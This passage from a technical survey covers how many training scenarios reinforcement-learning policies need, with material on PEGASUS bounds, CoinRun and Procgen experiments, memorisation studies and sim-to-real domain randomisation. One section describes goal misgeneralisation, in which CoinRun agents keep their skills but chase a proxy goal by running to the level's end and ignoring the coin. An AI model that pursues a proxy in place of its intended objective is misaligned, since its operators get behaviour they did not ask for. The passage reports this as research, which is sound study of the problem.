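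Kearns and colleagues avoid some of the double counting. On a finite set of scenarios, policies that choose the same actions get the same score, so only distinct patterns of behaviour matter. They measure how varied these patterns can be by the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the policies can produce every possible combination of two actions. This makes the bound finite even when the set of policies is infinite. But for a rule that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, so the requirement still grows as the policy gets larger.

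Wang and colleagues derived a bound that uses smoothness instead. If a small change in the weights can change the return by at most $\beta$ times as much, the gap between training score and expected return is of order

$$\beta\sqrt{m/n},$$

where $m$ is the number of weights, plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy class. The gaps they measured for networks of different sizes, given in the first section, follow this only loosely. From the smallest network to the largest, $\sqrt m$ grows by a factor of 4.1, while the gap only doubled. Making the policy smoother changed even less. A measure of how sharply the trained policy reacts to its inputs fell from 2.2 million to 33,000, and the gap fell only from 0.55 to 0.47.

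They acknowledge that the bound cannot explain why networks with so many weights generalise. One possible fix is to compress the trained network into a smaller one that behaves almost the same, then apply the bound to the smaller network. Researchers had done this for supervised learning, but nobody had shown that it works for reinforcement learning.

Another repair, called a PAC-Bayes bound, replaces the number of policies with a distance. The experimenter picks a probability distribution over weights before seeing any scenarios, and training produces a second distribution, for example the trained weights plus random noise. The bound depends on how far the second distribution is from the first, so a huge network whose weights barely moved would count as simple. The noise is hard to choose, because too little concentrates the second distribution so much that the distance becomes very large,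 and too much stops the policy from scoring well.

### What the simulator has to be like

When the set of policies is infinite, PEGASUS depends both on limiting that set and on how the simulator uses its random numbers. Two simulators can describe exactly the same task and still use their random numbers differently.

In an invented one-step game, the policy picks a whole number $k$ and wins with probability one half, whatever it picks. A simulator could draw a long string of random binary digits for each scenario and award a win if the first digit is 1. All policies then win and lose on the same scenarios, so there is nothing to overfit. A different simulator could award a win if the $k$-th digit is 1. Each policy still has the same odds, but their outcomes are now independent. With 10 scenarios and strings of 10,000 digits, about ten values of $k$ will win every time in training, but they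 will win only half the time on new scenarios. With unlimited digits, no number of training scenarios would prevent this overfitting, even though the policy consists of a single number.

Ng and Jordan's guarantees for infinite policy classes therefore need conditions on $g$ too. Either the way $g$ turns random numbers into outcomes must not be too complex, or $g$ must be smooth, so that similar actions under the same draw lead to similar states. Physical simulators are often smooth most of the time. In the helicopter model, a crash ended the flight with a reward of −50,000, which caused a sudden drop in an otherwise smooth score. Ng and colleagues still found good policies by hill-climbing, but they had to check that each step raised the score and shorten any step that didn't.

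Access to the random numbers also determines how computation grows with episode length. Kearns and colleagues assumed only that they could sample a random next state from the simulator. To reuse one scenario for every policy, they built a tree with a branch for each possible action at each step, which takes about $2^H$ nodes for two actions and $H$ steps. For a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of at most 1 per step and a tolerance of one point, their formula gives an $H$ of about 527, so the tree would have more than $10^{158}$ nodes.

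PEGASUS needs only 527 sets of random numbers for the same scenario, because the random number for step 10 is the same whether the policy braked or accelerated at step 9. Ng and Jordan proved that the number of scenarios PEGASUS needs grows only polynomially with the horizon. The difference is smaller in practice because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, a program can build only the branches that its candidate policies visit.

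The bound still depends on the horizon through the smoothness. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, $\nu$ describes how much a difference between two states can grow in one step, including the policy's reaction to it. For an undiscounted 128-step episode, the part of $\beta$ that depends on $\nu$ is about 8,300 if $\nu = 1$ and about 22 million if $\nu = 1.1$. Because the bound is proportional to $\beta/\sqrt n$, keeping it the same when $\nu$ rises from 1 to 1.1 would take roughly seven million times as many scenarios.

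A different way of counting avoids most of this. We can place a grid over the possible weights, fine enough that every policy has a neighbour on the grid whose return differs by at most $e$ in every scenario. If the weights lie within a ball of radius 1, $(3\beta/e)^m$ grid points are enough. Using that number as $K$ in the finite formula guarantees an error of at most $3e$ for all policies, and $\beta$ now appears only inside a logarithm. With $e = 0.05$ and the other constants set to 1, going from $\nu = 1$ to $\nu = 1.1$ requires only about 1.6 times as many scenarios. The required number of scenarios now grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially, although it is still multiplied by the number of weights.

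None of these smoothness arguments work when the simulator moves between discrete states, because an arbitrarily small change in the policy can switch the next state from one value to another. Wang and colleagues state that their main theorem does not apply in this case.

Later work has used the same separation of policy and randomness to study changes in the environment. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers policies that act on camera images and meet visual distractors, such as a new background, only at test time. In its bounds on the generalization gap, the most important factor is how much the policy's internal representations of training and test images differ. This gap is an example of the loss from narrow scenarios described in the first section.

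### When the search overfits the fixed draws

Strens and Moore (2001), in *Direct Policy Search Using Paired Statistical Tests*, tested PEGASUS on mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and on a difficult chase between a pursuer and an evader. They found that policies could overfit the fixed scenarios. Changing the scenarios during learning could improve generalisation, as could comparing policies with a statistic other than the difference in average return.

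Their results separate two things that PEGASUS combines: comparing policies on the same draws and keeping those draws fixed throughout training. A fair comparison requires only the first. A search can draw a new set for each comparison, run both policies on it and then discard it. In the earlier example, the variance of the difference would still be 20 instead of 200, and a policy's luck on one set would give it no advantage on the next. However, the score would no longer be a fixed function, so the search would again have to deal with some noise.

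*Policy Search using Paired Comparisons* (Strens and Moore, 2002), a longer version of the work, reports that pairing also helped search methods that are themselves random, such as differential evolution, which breeds new policies by combining old ones. These methods learned faster when they varied the number of trials per comparison, which makes sense because they can reject a clearly worse policy after a few trials.

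Ng said in the lecture that PEGASUS had typically worked for policies with perhaps 30 or 40 parameters, "but not thousands". He was talking about the difficulty of the search, but the risk of overfitting also grows with the number of parameters. A controller with 30 weights that reacts to the current tilt and speed has little room to store what the wind will do at second 12 of scenario 7. A large network might be able to store this, particularly if it can identify each scenario from its starting state.

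Fixed seeds remain common advice for comparing candidate programs (see the section on algorithms evolved by language models), but fresh scenarios avoid the counting problem in the final check. If the policy was finished before anyone drew them, $K$ is 1, and 738 scenarios give an estimate within 0.05 at 95% confidence, however many weights the policy has. Using them to choose among 20 saved versions of the policy requires 1,337 scenarios for the same guarantee.

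## CoinRun and Procgen: how many game levels a policy needs

Procedural generation means writing rules that build game levels instead of designing each level by hand. The rules use random numbers, determined by a seed, to choose the layout and obstacles, so the same seed always produces the same level. Researchers can train a policy on any number of levels and test it on others from the same generator. The generalisation gap is the training score minus the score on these held-out levels, and it estimates the memorised-draws term from the first section separately from the other two terms. Procedural generation is also used outside games. *DiscoGen* (2026), for example, generates tasks in which a program has to discover machine-learning algorithms.

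### Thousands of levels for a simple game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure this gap. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past pits, saws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. An episode ends when the character reaches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

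The CoinRun paper trained policies on eight sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, plus an unbounded set in which practically every episode brought a new level. Each policy trained for 256 million time steps. The paper repeated the experiment five times with newly generated sets and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes. The policy trained on the unbounded set played about two million levels. If episodes were about as long in the other runs, a policy with 100 levels played each one roughly 20,000 times, and a policy with 16,000 played each about 125 times.

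The experiment compared Nature-CNN, a three-layer image-processing network from early Atari work, with IMPALA-CNN, a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels completed.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
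| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks completed almost every training level but only two thirds of the new ones. Cobbe and colleagues describe Nature-CNN's overfitting as substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000. Its gap between training and new levels is 12 points at 4,000 levels and 1.7 at 16,000. IMPALA-CNN's gap is 1.8 points at 4,000 levels. At 16,000 it is 0.3, which is smaller than the variation between repeats.

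These numbers are large for such a simple game but tiny compared with the 222 million scenarios that the worst-case formula in the previous section gives for a policy with 50,000 weights. The effect of network size was also the opposite of what that formula suggests. A larger version of IMPALA-CNN, with more layers and twice as many channels in each, did even better on new levels after training on 500. In Wang and colleagues' artificial control problem, however, the largest network had the widest gap.

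The number of levels needed also depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues trained policies on random mazes, where the policy sees only the nine-by-nine patch around it. A policy trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of them and 87.5% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only at 128,000 training mazes. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins to find, the gap had nearly closed at 6,400 levels, with average scores of 11.7 on training levels and 11.4 on new ones. Both scores kept rising as levels were added, to about 16 with an unlimited supply, so a closed gap doesn't show that a policy has had enough levels. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that more training seeds also improve generalisation in tasks with continuous movements.

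If levels are scarce, regularisation can recover part of the loss. This is the general name for methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Cobbe and colleagues tested four of them on 500 CoinRun levels:

- a penalty on large weights
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network
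- data augmentation, which here meant covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours

Each method improved scores on new levels. Combining the weight penalty, batch normalisation and augmentation was only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests that they correct much the same problem.

### Sixteen games

CoinRun became the first game in Procgen, a benchmark of 16 procedurally generated games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The others include mazes and space shooters. For each game, the team trained policies on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, training each policy for 200 million steps. The policies strongly overfitted small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen levels took as many as 10,000 training levels.

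In many of the games, the training score went up once the training set passed a certain size, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues' explanation is that a varied set includes easy levels, where the policy can learn skills it needs on the hard ones. They also trained on a single difficult level in each of eight games. Their standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), never earned any reward on these levels in 200 million steps. Too few scenarios can therefore stop a policy from learning at all, and comparing training and test scores would not reveal this, since both would be zero.

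A small gap between scores on training levels and new levels can be a bad sign. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some Procgen games have a small gap only because the policy plays badly on both sets of levels. The score on new levels is therefore more useful than the gap.

Full curves took too much computation to run routinely, so they recommended training on 500 levels at the hard setting, or 200 at the easy one, and testing on the full range. They chose 500 because agents were just beginning to generalise at about that size. The easy version is still in use. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on seeds 0 to 199 and tests on seeds from 200 upward. The protocol limits the number of training levels to show differences between algorithms, but someone who wants a good policy should use far more.

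Another experiment used a fixed sequence of levels, as in an ordinary Atari game. The policy always began on the same first level and advanced to the next only if it succeeded. It rarely got beyond the twentieth. Policies became competent on the first several levels, but when Cobbe and colleagues tested them on levels drawn at random from the full range, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

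### How much a network can memorise

Procgen games are deterministic once the seed is fixed, so a stored sequence of actions could solve any single level. With hundreds of levels, a policy needs the screen image at least to identify the level, but it can then repeat the actions that worked there in training.

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) measured the extent of this kind of memorisation in mazes containing two objects worth +1, two worth −1, and a key that adds 0.1 and ends the episode. The best possible score is 2.1, and a policy that fails to reach the key within 200 steps loses a point. In the simplest version, an empty nine-by-nine room, policies scored 2.1 on their training levels regardless of how many there were. On new rooms, they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 levels, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after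 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the general rule. In each training level, every object had a 50% chance that the sign of its reward was reversed. The level's seed determined these reversals, so they were the same each time the level came up. An object's appearance no longer indicated its value, so a policy could score well only by recognising the level and remembering which objects to take. After training on 1,000 of these levels, policies scored 2.0 on them and −0.1 on normal levels. With 10,000 levels, the training score fell to 1.2, so the networks were running out of capacity.

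The same networks generalised well when the rewards followed a rule, so a network that can memorise a thousand rooms won't necessarily do so. Much depends on its design. Unlike a fully connected network, a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it tends to treat an object the same way wherever it appears. After training on 100 normal rooms, large convolutional networks averaged 1.4 on new ones and fully connected networks 0.9, even though the convolutional networks were at least as good at memorising the scrambled rooms.

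### Noise as a remedy and as a test

Sticky actions ruined the Brute's memorised sequences, but they did much less to stop policies from memorising levels. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with sticky actions at probability 0.25, with random starting positions, and with both. Scores on new mazes improved a little, but in the empty rooms the policies still learned the scrambled rewards almost perfectly.

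They also tested policies trained without noise by adding noise while scoring them on their training levels. Even with the noise, policies that failed on new mazes kept their high scores.

Individual episodes show why. When a sticky action pushed a policy trained on ten mazes one square off its route, the policy stepped back and carried on. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a "soft" lookup table, in which nearby positions lead to the same stored answer. The policy got stuck when they started it in a distant part of the same maze, so a random start can expose memorisation. But random starts did not expose policies trained on many scrambled mazes, because those policies had learned to find their way around as well as memorising what each object was worth.

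Cobbe and colleagues reported a better result for noise in CoinRun, again with 500 training levels. They either replaced some of the policy's actions with random ones or increased the entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices unpredictable. Each change improved scores on new levels more than any of the four regularisation methods.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they address different questions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a policy can still memorise when there is noise, and whether noise reveals that it has, while Cobbe and colleagues tested whether noise raises the score on new levels. It did in both studies. The scrambled mazes were also a much harsher test, because noise can favour a general rule over a memorised route, but those mazes had no general rule for the values of objects.

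The games probably matter too. A wrong step in the maze wastes a move or two, and the policy can see the whole room and correct it. In CoinRun, a wrong action at the edge of a pit can be fatal, so under noise, reacting to what is on the screen works better than repeating a memorised run with exact timing. Zhang and colleagues' policies also trained with an entropy bonus, which did not stop them from memorising the scrambled mazes. But neither paper tested the same noise in both games, so this explanation is untested. The size of the benefit in CoinRun is also somewhat uncertain, because the noisy runs lasted 512 million steps and those with the weight penalty only 256 million.

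Adding noise during training is thus reasonable, but it is a poor substitute for testing on held-out levels. Zhang and colleagues recommend separate training and test sets even when the environment is already random.

### When the training levels favour the wrong strategy

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general account of what goes wrong when there are few training levels. In its example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. With a limited set of training zoos, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of the maps in new zoos correctly, it would do better there to look through the windows, even though that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

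The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent can't see some of that information. The zoo is an ordinary MDP because the map shows exactly where the otters are. But a robot that can't reliably read new maps faces the same problem as one that can't see where the otters are. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP because the robot's own lack of knowledge makes the task partially observable.

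Let $D$ be everything the training levels revealed, and let $P(M \mid D)$ be the probability that the full task is $M$, given that evidence. If $J_M(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in task $M$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

This equals the expected return on new levels if the probabilities assigned before training were right. Ordinary training maximises only the return on the training levels, as if they determined how every other level works.

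Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a guessing game. A policy sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its category until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard learner named every training picture correctly, but when it got a new picture wrong, it repeated the same guess until the episode ended. A policy that ruled out its failed guesses had the same training score and did better on new pictures.

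Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2, and the episode stops after 20 guesses. Always answering "shirt" loses $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ points on average. Trying "shirt" and then "coat" loses 0.2. A policy without memory can't base its next guess on earlier ones, so its best option is to guess at random. If it names the right category with probability $q$ on each try, it makes $1/q - 1$ wrong guesses on average, and the expected number of points lost is lowest when each category's $q$ is proportional to the square root of its probability. The best random policy here guesses "shirt" two thirds of the time and "coat" one third, and loses 0.8 points on average.

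Randomness can therefore partly replace memory, which may be why noise and entropy bonuses often help. The right amount depends on how uncertain the policy should be. The policy should act decisively in a maze like those it trained on, but some random exploration may help it escape an unfamiliar one. Ghosh and colleagues prove that methods that add randomness without accounting for this uncertainty can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

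The paper's method, LEEP, estimates the uncertainty by training four policies on different, overlapping samples of the training levels. The final policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A penalty during training discourages the four from moving too far from this combined policy. With 200 training levels per game, LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth.

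When PPO trained on only 50 levels of the game Maze, its score on new levels fell until it was worse than the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline. In Maze, four policies combined without LEEP's penalty also beat PPO, but by less than LEEP did, so part of LEEP's gain came from using several policies.

### The coin that was always on the right

Every CoinRun seed puts the coin at the far right, so going to the coin and running to the end of the level earn the same reward. Training on more seeds from this generator therefore can't teach a policy which of the two to do.

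Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on CoinRun and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The policies still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the policy keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. This failure belongs to the narrow-scenarios term of the first section's identity, because $P$ contains only coins on the right and $Q$ contains coins elsewhere.

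A policy can hit a moved coin by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, trained a policy on 100,000 levels, and the policy got the moved coin 59.1% of the time. A program that chose at random between moving right and jumping right got it 55.5% of the time. The small difference may come from the trained policy being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

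Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the learner that predicts future reward. Its predictions were highest at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the policy ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it. So the two parts of the learner had learned different substitutes for the coin.

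A small number of levels with randomly placed coins helped far more than additional ordinary levels could have. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the policies went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for a policy to find them anywhere. But in a maze game where the target was a piece of cheese near one corner, policies kept relying on the location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

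In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues varied the share of informative levels from 0.001% to 10% in three simple maze games. Policies trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. These policies got new levels throughout training, so a shortage of seeds did not cause them to pursue the wrong goal.

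The threshold arises because training can miss a small difference in average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of levels distinguishes the true goal from the substitute. A policy that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most $\alpha$ in average return, or one percentage point when $\alpha = 0.01$. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, we can't rule out that policy from the training score.

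A fixed training set adds another risk, because two per cent of 500 levels is only ten, and the maze experiments suggest that a network could memorise those ten and still run to the right in every other level. In most of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' tests, choosing levels by how far the policy fell short of the best possible score made the informative ones more common, but it didn't always prevent the failure (see the section on designing the scenarios).

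### Levels that the generator doesn't make

Some omissions in a level generator are harder to notice than the regularity in the coin's position. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, wrote level generators for four arcade-style games. Each could produce between about $10^8$ and $10^{24}$ levels, depending on the difficulty setting. The policies got a new level in every episode, so they had no fixed set to memorise. Justesen and colleagues then tested the policies on new generated levels and on the five levels that people had designed for each game.

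The table shows average scores as a percentage of the maximum. The generated levels are at the highest difficulty, and each row uses the training method that did best on those levels.

| Game | New generated levels | Human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 45–76% |
| Zelda | 66% | 11–47% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 10–20% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% |

Solarfox skills carried over well, though that result comes from a single training run. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, the policies won 57% of generated levels but none of the human-designed ones.

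Justesen and colleagues compared the levels' layouts statistically to find out why. One human-designed Frogs level has a river in the row where the player starts, which their generator never produces. The other four looked similar to some of the generated levels, and the failure on those remains unexplained. In Boulderdash, all five human-designed levels were far from anything the generator made. They have a fixed amount of open space, while the generated ones are more varied and look like caves. Such a comparison can reveal kinds of level that the generator misses, but a policy can still score badly on levels that look similar to the generated ones, as in Frogs.

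Training on the human-designed levels didn't solve the problem either, because there were so few. Policies trained on four of the Zelda levels averaged between 7.0 and 8.2 points on those four and 1.9 on the fifth.

Recent work still finds large failures of this kind. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), policies trained on randomly generated levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates, never solved any of a dozen hand-designed puzzles. Policies trained on levels chosen because the learner found them difficult solved one of those puzzles in every attempt and made progress on most of the others. But in drone racing, *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) trained one policy that flew unfamiliar racetracks both in simulation and on a real drone. Its training method combined varied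 generated tracks with regularisation and adaptive switching between tracks.

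## Robots trained in simulation and tested on hardware

In the game experiments above, the test levels ran in the same program as the training levels, so there were no simulator quirks to measure. A robot's simulator is a model of the machine, and its values for friction, motor delays and sensor errors are all somewhat wrong. A policy can fit these wrong values as easily as it can memorise a maze. Trials on the real robot directly measure how much performance is lost as a result, but they are slow, so most of the results below use 10 to 100 trials per method.

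### Too little noise, and too much

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex evolved small neural networks to control the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of networks in simulation, then breeds new ones from the better performers, with random changes. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) tested how much noise the simulation should contain.

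They built their simulator from measurements of the real robot. They then evolved controllers with no noise, with the measured amount of noise, and with twice that amount. For each noise level they did five evolutionary runs on each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. They then loaded the controllers onto the robot and scored each one out of ten for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour.

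| Noise in the simulator | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are the experimenters' own judgement, and five runs is a small sample. Individual controllers show more clearly what went wrong at the extremes. One controller that evolved without noise always turned exactly 90 degrees in simulation, which took it repeatedly around the arena without a collision. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this path and hit objects on the side where the network ignored its sensors.

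A light-seeking controller from the noisiest simulator failed for the opposite reason. It used one sensor on each side of the robot. When the robot faced the lamp, both readings were just below the level that made the network drive forwards, but the simulated noise occasionally pushed them over it. The real sensors were less noisy, so the robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

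### Randomising what the controller should ignore

A controller can evolve to depend on simulator noise that is present in every trial. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, therefore changed the simulator between trials as well as adding noise during them. Each controller's score was its average over ten trials, so a controller that relied on a particular simulator setting would do badly in most of them.

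Jakobi built a rough model of the features that a controller has to rely on, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands, and varied them a little so that controllers would tolerate errors in the model. Other features are in a simulator only because the program needs some value there, and he varied these so much that no controller could benefit from using them.

Jakobi's main example was a T-shaped maze. The robot drives down a corridor, passes a lamp on its left or right, and must turn to that side at the junction. The simulator had only straight corridors and no junction. When the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program rotated it 90 degrees and put it in the middle of a second corridor. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi made the infrared readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random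 in the rest, so that a reliable controller had to ignore them. He also varied the corridor's width between 13 and 23 centimetres, along with the robot's starting direction, its steering error and the range of its sensors.

The simulator consisted of about 300 lines of code and two small tables. Evolution took about four hours on a workstation, while the same number of trials on a real robot would have taken over 17 months. Jakobi tested one evolved controller in 60 consecutive real trials, and it turned the right way every time. Twenty of those trials used a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in training.

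The method depends on the designer noticing which features are false. Jakobi considers this the hardest part of making these features unreliable, because they are often accidental by-products of the modelling. If the variation is too great, no reliable controller evolves.

### How many physics settings to sample

Researchers now call this approach domain randomisation. The designer specifies a range or probability distribution for each physical parameter, such as mass, friction coefficient or delay, and the simulator draws new values during training. Each draw is part of a scenario, so a policy trained on $n$ draws has an optimisation bias, as it would with any other finite set of scenarios. Muratore and colleagues' SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment) uses this bias to decide when $n$ is large enough.

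The rule concerns the optimality gap of a policy $\pi$, which is how far its expected return falls short of the best possible:

$$G(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} R_P(\pi') - R_P(\pi).$$

Nobody can compute these averages over infinitely many settings, so SPOTA uses $n$ freshly drawn settings instead:

$$\hat G_n(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \hat R_n(\pi') - \hat R_n(\pi).$$

If $\pi$ was trained on other settings, its average score on the fresh ones is correct in expectation. The maximum is too high by the optimisation bias $b_n$, so

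$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat G_n(\pi)\big] = G(\pi) + b_n.$$

The estimate is therefore too high on average, which makes it a cautious basis for stopping. It becomes small only when the policy is close to the best one and the bias is small as well. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a set of physics settings, five at first, and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw 20 further sets. Train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
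3. Compare the candidate with each reference policy on that reference's own settings, using the same starting states and sensor noise for both.
4. Resample the differences many times to get an upper 95% confidence limit on their average.
5. If the limit exceeds a chosen threshold, enlarge all the sets and train a new candidate.

With the published settings, only a fifth of the simulated experience trains the policy that will run on the robot. The rest goes into the 20 reference policies.

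The formula also assumes that training finds the best policy for each reference set, which no general-purpose learning algorithm can guarantee. When a reference policy does worse than the candidate on the reference's own settings, SPOTA searches the other references for a better one and counts the difference as zero if it finds none. A weak learning algorithm can therefore make the gap look small, which Muratore and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

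They computed the bias itself only for the full version of their catapult example, where Venus is more likely than Mars and the springs differ. With 30 sampled planets, the bias was 0.91 metres. The best spring setting gives an average height of about 30 metres, so the tuned policy looked about 3% better than was achievable. For the robots, they reported only the upper limit on the gap.

### Two balancing robots

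Muratore and colleagues used two robots, one that tilts a plate to bring a ball to the plate's centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They randomised gravity, masses, dimensions, motor efficiency and the delay between command and action, which was up to 60 milliseconds for the plate and 20 for the cart. Their policies were small networks with two layers of 16 units.

SPOTA was compared with PPO and EPOpt (Ensemble Policy Optimization). PPO, the standard algorithm from the Procgen experiments, trained only on the manufacturer's parameter values. EPOpt, like SPOTA, randomises the physics, but it concentrates on the worst fifth of outcomes. SPOTA stopped when its limit on the gap was 46 points for the plate and 55 for the cart. A policy could earn at most one point per step, before discounting, and simulated episodes lasted up to 2,000 steps for the plate and 2,500 for the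 cart.

Each policy had 40 hardware trials with the plate, five from each of eight starting positions, and ten with the cart. The PPO policies had solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they succeeded in only two trials with the plate and none with the cart. Both randomised methods succeeded in most cases.

These results support domain randomisation much more than the stopping rule. EPOpt, which has no stopping rule, also transferred. The experiment also did not include a policy trained on a small, fixed number of random settings, so the first five might have been enough.

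### Choosing the ranges

The simplest way to choose the ranges is to train a policy, try it on the robot, adjust the ranges by hand and repeat. OpenAI did this for several months in an earlier project, in which a five-fingered robot hand turned a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took too long or reached 50 orientations in a row.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) later reran the same policy after modifying the hand and its simulator. They also trained new policies, some with the old ranges and others with a method that widens the ranges automatically. The table gives the number of orientations reached in a row.

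| Policy | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy, original trials | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| Earlier policy, run again | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, old ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The old ranges had suited the old hardware, and nobody had retuned them. The problem did not show in the simulated scores because the simulator also used the old ranges. In that simulator, the policy trained on the old ranges did slightly better than the policy that was nearly five times as good on the real hand.

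Automatic domain randomisation, the method behind the last two rows, begins with a single simulator set to values measured on the robot. It repeatedly picks one parameter, sets it to one end of its current range and draws the others at random. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them and moves the end outwards if the policy did well or inwards if the policy did badly. The ranges therefore grow only as fast as the policy learns to cope with them.

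The two policies with equal training time also used the same network design and computing power, so comparing them is fair. The longest run had more training time and computing power, so its gain did not come from wider ranges alone. Each real-world average comes from only ten trials, and the standard error of the best one is 6.4.

Akkaya and colleagues found an even larger effect for the network that estimates the position of a Rubik's cube from camera images. When they trained it without randomised lighting, colours and camera positions, its average error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

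Researchers can also fit the ranges to trials on the real robot. In *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) treat the mean and spread of each parameter as settings to tune. They train a policy with one choice of settings, run it on the robot a few times and record the average return. A statistical model then predicts the real return for untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. They next try the settings with the largest expected improvement.

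They tested this on a pendulum that has to swing itself upright, training 20 policies per method and running each five times. Policies trained without randomisation failed completely. The median policy succeeded with both fitted and fixed ranges, but results varied much more with fixed ranges. Some of this variation may be because they drew the fixed settings at random instead of tuning them by hand. The fitted means were within 10% of the data sheet values.

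In the other task, a robot arm had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The policy was open-loop, with time as its only input, like the memorised sequences of the Brute. Such a policy can't correct a swing that goes wrong, but training on varied strings and balls favours a motion that still works when the physics is slightly different. Fitting the ranges improved results on the real robot in this task too.

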